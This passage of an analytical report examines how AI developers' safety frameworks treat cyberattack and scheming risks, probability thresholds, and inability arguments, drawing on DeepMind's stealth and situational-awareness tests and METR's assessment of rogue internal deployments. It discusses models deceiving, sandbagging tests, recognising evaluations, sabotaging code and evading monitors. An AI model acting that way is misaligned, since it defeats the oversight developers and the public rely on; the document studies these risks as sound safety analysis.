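Persuasion is still outside OpenAI's main framework, but it has returned as harmful manipulation in the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. That document lists manipulation, including election interference, as one of four systemic risks. Manipulation is the only one of the four without tiers describing increasingly dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A model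 could therefore become much more persuasive without reaching any tier that OpenAI has defined.

### Cyberattack in Anthropic's risk reports

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all set thresholds for cyberattack, but Anthropic's risk reports do not treat it as a separate priority threat. The February report covered sabotage, automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons threat. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the August report's three threat models as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

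As Mowshowitz understands it, Anthropic's reason is that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. That fits the February report, in which Anthropic gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples of catastrophic risk. A cyberattack could meet OpenAI's less demanding definition of severe harm through economic damage alone. The two companies could therefore agree on how likely a major cyberattack is and still classify it differently.

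Mowshowitz finds the exclusion odd and thinks a developer has to deal with cyber risk in practice. Anthropic's decisions support him. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, through a programme to secure critical software. Fable 5, the version it released more widely, has identical weights but broader filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic also considers cyber skills when it judges whether someone has successfully distilled a model, meaning trained another model on its outputs. One of its tests is whether the copy improves on high-risk evaluations, which include cyber-offence.

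Anthropic also tracks criminal use of its models through a separate programme. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to measure how far AI increased the speed, scale and depth of the attackers' work. The company has therefore made someone responsible for this danger, as a narrow scope requires. But past cases can't replace a risk assessment, which has to estimate attacks that have not happened yet. Anthropic's risk reports give each priority threat an overall rating, but the company publishes no equivalent rating for cyberattack.

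Cyber skills enter the reports indirectly. In February, Anthropic's sabotage threat model included an AI system that inserts vulnerabilities into software and exploits them. This covers attacks a model carries out for its own ends, but not a criminal using the model to attack a hospital.

### Scheming in the 2024 frameworks

In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who followed the safety practices of AI companies, argued that the leading developers' plans did not address the threat of a scheming model escaping. He examined the first versions of the Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks, an early version of OpenAI's, and the commitments companies had made at a summit in Seoul. He found much the same implicit safety case in all of them. The developer would test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it and, if it found any, would stop users from exploiting them.

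This argument depends on the danger coming from users. Stein-Perlman pointed out that developers also run models internally to help build the next ones, and that this work can give a model access to computing power and model weights. A scheming model might copy itself out of the data centre or take control of the computers it runs on. Filters that stop customers from asking about biological weapons would not prevent either, and a test just before public release could come too late.

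Anthropic had given the clearest reason for waiting. It argued that models at the next level it was planning for would probably be unable to survive on their own or get past even simple security measures. It also promised to extend its plan before building models that posed a risk of escape, and its early ideas for that stage included an "affirmative case" that a model would not try to undermine safety measures. Stein-Perlman accepted that Anthropic was a partial exception, but said it had offered almost nothing specific on how to prevent an escape. He recommended safety cases based on control, which rely on safeguards that should hold even if the model tries to defeat them.

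All four companies now address the threat, but they give it different weight. Anthropic has gone furthest: it makes sabotage a priority and includes models it runs only internally. Two of Anthropic's eight pathways involve a model escaping or running without authorisation inside the company. Meta includes scenarios in which a model disables its monitors or changes its behaviour to evade them, and recognises that control could fail during internal use.

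Among OpenAI's tracked categories, only cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment at the High threshold, and they apply to large-scale internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, expresses concern about the cyber threshold because whether the safeguards apply depends on where OpenAI sets it. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* describes loss of control more directly. Its second tier includes a model that can reliably evade detection across many kinds of test. Its third includes a model for which monitors could not reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts on self-improvement.

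Until April 2026, Google DeepMind treated misalignment as a separate, exploratory area. It then merged misalignment with risks from automated AI research. A model now reaches a "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level if the company "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. A lack of good evidence therefore counts towards including the threat, which is the opposite of its effect under a measurability criterion. But the GovAI reviewer calls the definition "notably vague" and says it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached the level.

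Once a model reaches that level, Google DeepMind must periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from sensitive internal uses. The framework requires a safety case only at the higher, critical levels, which for this area depend on how far a model has accelerated or could automate AI research. A model could therefore be stealthy enough to raise doubts about human control and still not require a safety case on that ground.

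## What "implausible" means: probability, expected harm and doubt about the argument

A developer that calls a scenario implausible could mean that its estimated probability is low, that nobody knows a mechanism for it, that nobody has seen it happen, or that its expected harm (probability multiplied by damage) is small. OpenAI's test of plausibility requires only a causal path to harm, while Anthropic also considers likelihood, so a scenario can pass OpenAI's test and Anthropic can still rank it low.

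The payroll company could reach opposite decisions depending on which meaning of "implausible" it used. Suppose its engineers estimate a one-in-1,000 chance each year that the coding agent plants a backdoor and the reviewer lets it through, which would cost $200 million. They also expect a rounding error to underpay some staff in most years, at a cost of about $2,000. They can describe how both failures would happen. The backdoor is improbable and has never occurred, but its expected cost is $200,000 a year, at least 100 times that of the rounding error.

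An event can also be likely even when nobody knows how it could happen. In 1954, American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg recount in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that the designers had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, an ingredient that supplied most of the energy. The designers therefore knew of no way the bomb could produce so large an explosion, even though it was almost certain to do so.

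A clean record can be weak evidence too. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about one in 100 launches. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger exploded in 1986. If the engineers were right, there was still about a 79% chance of 24 flights without a loss, so the record gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' figure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI policy, in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective measures and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

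The probability of a harm depends on what the analyst counts as the event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a harm can be improbable in any single interaction with an AI system but very probable over a year of use by the whole population. If a harm occurs once in 100 million conversations and a service handles a billion conversations a year, it will occur about ten times a year.

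### Numerical thresholds

Some regulators publish a figure and state what it measures. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue for similar limits in AI. They define a risk threshold as the highest estimated risk that a company or regulator will accept, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity.

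AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These describe what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting these thresholds asked mainly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes much the same criticism two years later, adding that capability thresholds often neglect factors outside the model, such as who might want to attack. The wording of a threshold can also make it hard to enforce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, where there is no agreed amount of uplift that counts as meaningful.

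A limit on risk would let a developer compare different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Without a limit, the developer might hold back a model because of a small biological risk while accepting a larger risk of cyberattack, and not notice the inconsistency. Koessler and colleagues also expect companies to be tempted to judge a risk acceptable once a model is ready to sell. Having already published a limit makes this harder to do. If a regulator sets the limit, it can let developers choose the cheapest safeguards that meet it.

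Their main argument against such limits is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on attackers. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that some uses of AI have no accident record from which to derive an acceptable failure rate, and that no major jurisdiction has set one. A numerical limit also gives developers an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps, such as how much a model helps someone acquire a pathogen and how much it helps with releasing it, so that no assessor controls the final figure. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. Crossing one might oblige a company to notify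 its board or run further tests.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate risk without accident statistics. Unlike a nuclear plant, a neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never listed. Assessors therefore trace each path from a feature of the system to a harm in society, place its likelihood and severity in broad bands (each perhaps ten times the one below), and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. Readers can then see what an estimate depends on, even if the estimate is poor.

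Somebody still has to choose the band, usually by asking experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how likely different levels of harm were over five years. Experts can give a number for almost anything, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that they may give too much weight to a recent, widely reported failure or a much-discussed theoretical risk. That bias could raise or lower an estimate for scheming, depending on what the experts had recently read.

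Numbers are easier to justify for misuse by people, because analysts can start from the harm that criminals already do without AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models how much harm AI would add to that baseline, but finds the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical limit. Sabotage by an AI system has no comparable baseline, so a strict limit is even harder to justify.

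People can still disagree about whether a numerical threshold has been crossed if they can't measure the quantity it refers to. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress from its rate before AI began to help. In August 2026, the company judged that its models had not caused such a doubling. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to extensive internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might have crossed the threshold by July.

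### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic states its overall conclusions about sabotage and misalignment in words. In February 2026 it rated the risk "very low but not negligible". In April it called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher" than for earlier models, so it kept the same label for a higher risk without stating the size of the increase. By August it had changed the label to "low".

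Mowshowitz complains that "very low", "low" and "medium" are not strictly defined, so the conclusion depends partly on the reader's impression. He would lean towards "medium" himself. Without definitions, it is hard to tell whether he and Anthropic disagree about the danger or only about what the word means. Two readers could interpret such terms very differently. The United Nations climate panel, for example, defines "very unlikely" as a probability of up to 10%, which would be alarming for a catastrophe.

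Words like "unlikely" are also hard to combine. In August, Anthropic concluded that severe, undetected misalignment across a wide range of situations was "very unlikely". It supported this with four claims, rating such misalignment "unlikely" in two and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. Four pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them, but only if they are reasonably independent, and readers can't tell from the words whether the stronger conclusion is justified. Mowshowitz found a problem with how Anthropic combined risks. The overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one source, but Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low" while suggesting that its arguments would probably still support "very low" for misalignment risk overall.

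A reasonable defence of verbal ratings is that a figure such as 0.3% would suggest a precision that nobody has. A developer could avoid false precision and still give readers a claim they can challenge by defining each rating as a wide range. For example, "very low" could mean less than one in 1,000 a year.

Outside reviewers can test the reasoning even when the scale is vague. METR (2026) agreed with the February rating for Opus 4.6, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak. Its confidence depended partly on the model having already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, and a few weeks of use can't rule out slow or rare harms. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR was more critical of the February argument about automated research and found that Anthropic had not adequately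 supported its "very low" rating.

### Doubt about the argument

A weak argument can have a true conclusion, but someone who relies on the argument needs to know what the risk would be if it failed. Ord and colleagues, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the reasoning in 2008. It has four premises:

1. A risk assessment gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. It can't fully allow for its own errors, because that would take a further argument, which could also be wrong.
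2. The actual probability has to include the possibility that the argument is unsound.
3. Arguments that look sound turn out to be flawed fairly often.
4. If the argument is flawed, the catastrophe may be far more likely than the assessment suggests.

It follows that when an assessment gives a very small probability, most of the real risk may come from the chance that the assessment is wrong. In symbols, with X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

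P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million if it is sound, but has a one-in-100 chance of a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the risk would be one in 100. The possible flaw therefore contributes 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000, to the total risk. The original one in a million adds little to this, so the total is about 100 times the argument's estimate. The table varies one figure at a time.

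| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 917,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10 |

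Making the calculated risk a thousand times smaller, as in the second row, has almost no effect, but checking the argument better or limiting the damage if it fails helps a great deal. The last row shows why doubt about the argument matters little for ordinary risks, where a small chance of error is negligible compared with the estimate itself.

For the third premise, Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. Long arguments are especially likely to contain errors. One safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so an error rate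 of one in 10,000 per step would give it roughly a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake.

That argument was flawed because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth, and nobody would be alive to observe it if they had. The collider had run for five years before the researchers Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected calculation put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. The episode supports the third premise better than the fourth, because the conclusion was still correct despite the flaw.

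Ord and colleagues examined the Large Hadron Collider, which was about to start up. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from it, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then the risk of destroying the Earth given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They saw no justification for a figure that low and asked for more work on the question. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a black-hole disaster having a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that low as an overall estimate.

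The same arithmetic applies to the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, in which a model has a less than one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing 1,000 deaths. If a flawed argument would leave a risk of one in 100, the chance that the argument is flawed can be no more than one in 100,000. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers are far from this level of confidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a small fragment of a case about cyber misuse, with seven parts that all had to hold. They found that 95% confidence in the whole fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each part, and they doubted that developers could reach even this. If a flawed argument would again leave a risk of one in 100, the remaining 5% chance of error would add one in 2,000 to the total risk.

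### Replies to the argument

One objection is that uncertainty could equally mean the true risk is lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary estimates, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it could be too low by far more.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is if the argument fails. A failed safety argument leaves people with what they had reason to believe without it, and is not itself evidence of danger. If other evidence already puts a risk at one in a million, losing one argument changes little. Castle Bravo's designers, by contrast, had little besides their model to predict the size of the explosion. Scheming is closer to the Castle Bravo case, because developers have no long record of capable AI systems to fall back on if an argument about a particular AI model proves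 wrong. The one in 100 figure in the example is only an illustration, and a developer could reasonably argue for a lower one if its reasons don't depend on the argument in question.

Critics also object that any argument could contain an error, so the demand has no end. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments can reduce the doubt. If two arguments each have a one-in-100 chance of being flawed and either would be enough on its own, both fail only once in 10,000 cases. The total risk in the example then falls to about one in 500,000. Physicists defended the Large Hadron Collider this way, arguing that any black holes it made should evaporate, that any that did not should be unable to lose their electric charge, and that neutral, stable ones that could quickly consume the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. The benefit disappears if the arguments share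 an assumption.

Ord and colleagues' argument could itself be wrong, but they calculate that even someone 90% sure that it is should raise their estimate of a risk reported as one in a billion to about one in ten million.

The argument means that a developer can't establish by calculation alone that a catastrophe is negligible. The developer also has to estimate how often safety arguments like its own fail, and explain what would protect people if this one did. The argument doesn't prove that any excluded AI scenario is likely, and it doesn't rule out a loose rating such as "very low".

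### Whether to ignore very small probabilities

Philosophers disagree about whether a developer that has shown a scenario's total probability to be tiny may ignore it however bad the outcome. Price argues that the worse the possible harm, the less likely it must be before anyone may set it aside. Emergency departments already accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. For technology that might threaten the whole species, Price takes the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

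The best argument for ignoring tiny probabilities is a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to use unknown powers to cause some immense harm. The threat is almost certainly empty, but however small a probability the victim gives it, the stranger can name a harm so large that paying minimises expected harm. A safety team that always minimised expected harm might likewise neglect probable accidents to guard against the most extreme scenario it had heard. Treating every probability below some cut-off as zero prevents this. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed a cut-off of one in 10,000, which was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, because such men did not worry about that risk.

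The main argument against a cut-off is that ignored risks add up. If a developer disregards 1,000 independent scenarios with a probability of one in 10,000 each, the chance that at least one occurs is about 9.5%. Whether a scenario falls below the cut-off also depends on how finely the developer divides the scenarios, much as a nuclear analyst could get a pipe break below a cut-off by counting each section of pipe separately. Defenders of cut-offs can reply that the limit should apply to the combined probability of everything left out. Dividing scenarios more finely would then not help the developer exclude them, but someone must still decide whether to combine the scenarios for one model, one company or the whole industry.

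It may be possible to resist the mugger without a cut-off. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world. With no plausible mechanism, the disaster seems just as likely to follow from not dropping it, so the two possibilities cancel out. Similarly, paying the mugger could bring about the harm as easily as prevent it. This gives a developer a reason to ignore scenarios for which nobody can describe a mechanism, but Castle Bravo shows the danger of doing so when a mechanism might have gone unnoticed. The argument doesn't justify ignoring the payroll backdoor, because planting it could obviously lead to theft and a second, independent reviewer would plainly make the theft harder.

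Price replies that the mugging objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that experts give are far from tiny. This is a fair answer for AI catastrophe as a whole, but a developer decides pathway by pathway, and each pathway may account for only a small part of the total risk. If a developer wants to leave out 200 scenarios and keep their combined risk below one in 1,000 a year, their probabilities must average less than one in 200,000 a year. It can check this only if it has kept a list of the scenarios it left out.

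## Excluding scheming because the model could not do it

A developer that argues from inability doesn't have to estimate how often its model would try to scheme. It only has to show that an attempt would fail. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model needs certain abilities to cause severe harm by scheming.
2. The developer's tests measure those abilities.
3. The model fails the tests.
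4. Therefore the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it tried.

Balesni and colleagues distinguish two versions of this argument. In "scheming inability", the model can't scheme because it doesn't understand its situation well enough or can't reason through a covert plan. In "harm inability", the model might scheme but could not cause an unacceptable outcome, even if nobody tried to stop it. In 2024 they already thought leading models were almost capable of the reasoning that scheming requires, though only in a form that people could oversee with some effort. A model may learn to hide small acts long before it can do great damage, so harm inability can still hold after scheming inability no longer does.

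Anthropic relied partly on such arguments in its 2025 pilot report, claiming that its model was unreliable on highly complex tasks and weak at deception. It also said it was not highly confident that its tests had drawn out these abilities well.

### Google DeepMind's argument

Google DeepMind published a detailed version of this argument in 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues. They considered three ways a misaligned model could cause severe harm from inside a company: sabotaging code, research or decisions. They argued that for any of these, the model would need to be as good as the most skilled humans at getting around oversight, which they call stealth. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, which means working out relevant facts about its own deployment and using them.

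The high bar for stealth comes from an analogy with employees. Phuong and colleagues reasoned that ordinary oversight has prevented all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under comparable oversight would have to be as skilled as those people to do the same.

A model would need both stealth and situational awareness to scheme, so the developer only has to show that it lacks one of them. Phuong and colleagues wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model plays a customer-support agent that can close more tickets by breaking the rules but loses points if occasional checks catch it. In one situational awareness test, the model can finish its task only if it notices that its own settings are holding it back and changes them. Phuong and colleagues concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading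 model, lacked both abilities and was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth tests and three of eleven situational awareness tests, with 50 attempts at each. It scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on many of the tests.

Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind accepted that users might occasionally encounter such deception, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. The inability argument therefore mattered, because there was some evidence that the model might try to scheme.

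Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported a success rate of almost 100% on three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had consistently solved. The model did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro on stealth. Google judged that it had still not reached the alert threshold, which is set below the dangerous level to give early warning, because its results on the other tests were inconsistent.

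The improvement matters even though the model stayed below the threshold. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If the two judgements are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are wrong. If the developer's confidence about situational awareness falls to 50%, that chance rises to 5%, and the case depends mostly on the stealth tests. Some errors would also make both judgements wrong at once, such as failing to notice that the model deliberately failed every test.

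### The outside review

Six reviewers, most of them from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, examined the 2025 argument as if Google had used it to decide whether to deploy a model. They spent about four person-months on the review and had little contact with the company, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026).

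Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, which the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for critical systems. It requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion. Reviewers check each step of the argument for "defeaters", or reasons it might fail, and the developer must either resolve each one or assess and accept the risk it leaves. Barrett and colleagues also drew up their own routes to harm, weighed how strongly the test results supported the claims, and wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments for the opposite conclusion.

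Many of the gaps the reviewers found left the argument's scope unclear, so an engineer could not tell which scenarios it excluded. Phuong and colleagues did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It was unclear whether "the model" included the software, memory and tools around it. "Internal deployment" could have meant Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. The main claim also covered any severe harm from the model, but most of the text discussed only harm from scheming.

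Google DeepMind had itself listed some defeaters but still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers inferred that the company had accepted the remaining risks, and objected that it had neither estimated them nor explained why they were acceptable.

To address these gaps, they recommend that a developer state which decision its safety case supports, define the harm, describe the system and its surroundings, supply its hazard analysis and say what would make the case expire. If the developer has to keep evidence confidential, it should say that the evidence exists and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. Reviewers should work out for themselves how harm could occur before reading the developer's analysis, so that they don't inherit its blind spots.

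The reviewers may have held the argument to too strict a standard, because they could not tell whether Google had used it in a deployment decision or published it as exploratory research. They praised its clarity and Google's decision to release the tests, and attributed the shortcomings to the state of the field. But Google did rely on the same reasoning for Gemini 3 Pro, so the criticisms apply to at least one real assessment.

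### Which abilities severe harm requires

Scheming means pursuing a goal covertly, so it requires some stealth and some awareness almost by definition. It is harder to determine how much of each a model would need.

Phuong and colleagues cited two earlier works as evidence of an expert consensus that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues found that these works supported only a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety. They also found no worked examples or case studies to support the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, only the short analogy with employees.

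People have caused great harm without unusual stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases a single bad change went out through a privileged channel, and ordinary controls failed to stop it.

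Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm, but CrowdStrike's meets it. A deliberate change could do as much damage as a careless one, so these incidents count against the argument's premise even though they were accidents and had nothing to do with scheming.

The reply is stronger for harms that take many steps. Suppose a model can hide a harmful act one time in five, and someone catches it whenever it fails. If the attempts are independent, its chance of hiding ten acts in a row is about one in ten million. Weak stealth therefore makes a long campaign of sabotage unlikely to go undetected, but it offers little protection against a single disastrous change.

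How much stealth a model needs also depends on who checks its work. At the payroll company, engineers read only the changes that the reviewing model flags, so the coding agent might need much less stealth than an employee whose manager reads everything. Barrett and colleagues point out that AI systems can work faster than employees, produce more than people can realistically check, and make the same mistake in many places at once. People checking a machine's output may also trust it too readily or tire of false alarms. A developer that assumes "default" human oversight therefore has to show that the oversight works.

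A model might also contribute to a disaster that it could not cause alone. The reviewers describe "precursor" pathways, in which today's model weakens a company's safety systems and a more capable successor later exploits the weakness. Phuong and colleagues recognised that sabotage could cause harm indirectly and in the future. If so, a developer has to ask what the present model could damage, and how much that damage would help a stronger one.

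### What a failed test shows

Google DeepMind said that Gemini 3.1 Pro fell below the alert threshold because its results were inconsistent, but did not say how consistent a model would have to be to reach it. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a review on the forum LessWrong, criticized the company for giving only a quick summary of such tests.

In 2025 Google DeepMind could defend a loose threshold by arguing that little depended on it. The company meant its misalignment levels only as illustrations then, and attached no explicit criteria for accepting risk. Since April 2026 more has depended on whether a model reaches those levels. The current framework applies an inability argument as a general rule. Google DeepMind can continue developing a model and release it if it reaches none of the levels, on the grounds that such a model should lack the abilities it would need to play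 a substantial part in serious harm.

The framework also sets a lower level for stealth than the 2025 argument does. A model reaches the framework's level when it can get around "basic oversight mechanisms", whereas Phuong and colleagues thought a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The lower level is more cautious because a model would reach it sooner.

To justify a pass mark, a developer would have to show how test scores relate to the ability to cause harm. It might ask skilled people to take the same tests and then attempt a harmless imitation of sabotage under the company's real oversight. If everyone who scored no better than the model was caught, that would give the pass mark some support. Without such evidence, solving only three of eleven tests does not show that the model is incapable of sabotage.

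Barrett and colleagues asked whether each result would be more likely if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. They drew a similar distinction between test performance and actual use. They rated the support as moderate for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably complete the test tasks, but weak for the claim that it lacked the same abilities in actual use.

One reason for the difference is that a deployed model may have much more information about its situation than a model in a test. Instructions, stored memory, company documents and the results of earlier actions can all provide facts that the model would not have inferred on its own. The reviewers listed eleven parts of a working system, including people, monitors and the language model, and objected that the tests covered only the language model. That objection is slightly too strong for the later tests, in which Google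 DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro extra software to help it reason and plan. But a test environment may still not give the model the same information and permissions it would have in deployment.

### Whether the model was trying

A low score is evidence of inability only if the model did its best. The third premise therefore depends on the model not sandbagging, and Barrett and colleagues objected that Google had not ruled out sandbagging.

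Sandbagging itself takes situational awareness, because a model has to realise that it is being tested, understand what a high score would lead to and fail convincingly. A model that did poorly on the awareness tests presumably could not do this if its scores reflect its real ability, but whether they do is the point in question. The argument works for a model that is clearly weak at everything and is least convincing for a capable model with oddly low results on these particular tests.

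Developers can look for independent evidence of sandbagging. Google DeepMind ran automated checks for it on Gemini 3 Pro and had people read samples of the model's reasoning. The company found transcripts in which the model was clearly aware of being in an artificial environment, but no examples of sandbagging. It also rated 99.98% of the transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the model's answers. It believed the written reasoning reflected the model's real reasoning on tasks that required reasoning, partly because the model's training did little to reward reasoning that merely looked safe.

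Reading transcripts for signs of deliberate failure provides useful evidence as long as models reason in writing and do so honestly. If a model could plan its failure without writing anything down, the transcripts would not reveal it. The method also depends on people recognising deliberate failure, which is harder on tests that an honest model would often fail too.

Models now recognise tests too often for developers to assume that they won't. Forkast, a news site, reported that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model was reasoning at length. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that Gemini models typically behaved more safely when they correctly recognised a test. Neither finding shows that a model hid its abilities, but models can often tell when they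 are being tested, which is one of the things a sandbagging model would need to do.

### How long a result stays valid

Phuong and colleagues extended their conclusion to the immediate successors of the models they tested, for up to four months. More generally, Google leaves a safety buffer. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of testing will not reach the dangerous level.

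The buffer has to be wider than the progress a model could make in that time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest this progress can be large. The model solved three previously difficult tests almost every time, only three months after Google published its report on Gemini 3 Pro.

Barrett and colleagues also point out that the developer is working to give the model the abilities it must lack for the argument to hold. Customers want agents that understand their surroundings, and the creativity and planning that stealth requires are useful for ordinary work. Even deception relies on understanding what other people know and believe, and that understanding improves a chatbot.

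Frequent testing is a reasonable answer to much of this. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment when a new version is capable enough to undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk, and can test more often if progress is faster than it expected. An inability argument can be valid even if it only holds for a short time. But a company can also change the system without training a new model, by giving the existing one better tools, more memory or wider access. The reviewers therefore want the safety case to name the events that would end its validity, which would include a change in deployment.

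### METR's assessment of internal agents

The best outside evidence on whether the exclusion still holds comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which METR published in May and which covers 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

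METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity: whether the agents were capable of harmful actions, whether they might attempt them, and whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. METR drew on its own tests, published research and a recent exercise in which it tried to find weaknesses from within Anthropic.

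METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' efforts to find and stop them. It expected this robustness to increase substantially in the following months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) repeated the conclusion in June, describing the possible rogue deployment as "minimal".

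METR said "plausibly" and did not claim that such a deployment had happened or was likely. Its finding is compatible with Google's claim about severe harm, since a small group of unauthorised agents that someone soon shuts down may do little damage. In Balesni and colleagues' terms, METR's evidence undermines the argument from scheming inability but leaves much of the argument from harm inability intact. A developer in early 2026 could reasonably say that its agents could not sustain a large rogue operation, but it could no longer exclude all covert action on the grounds that they were incapable of it.

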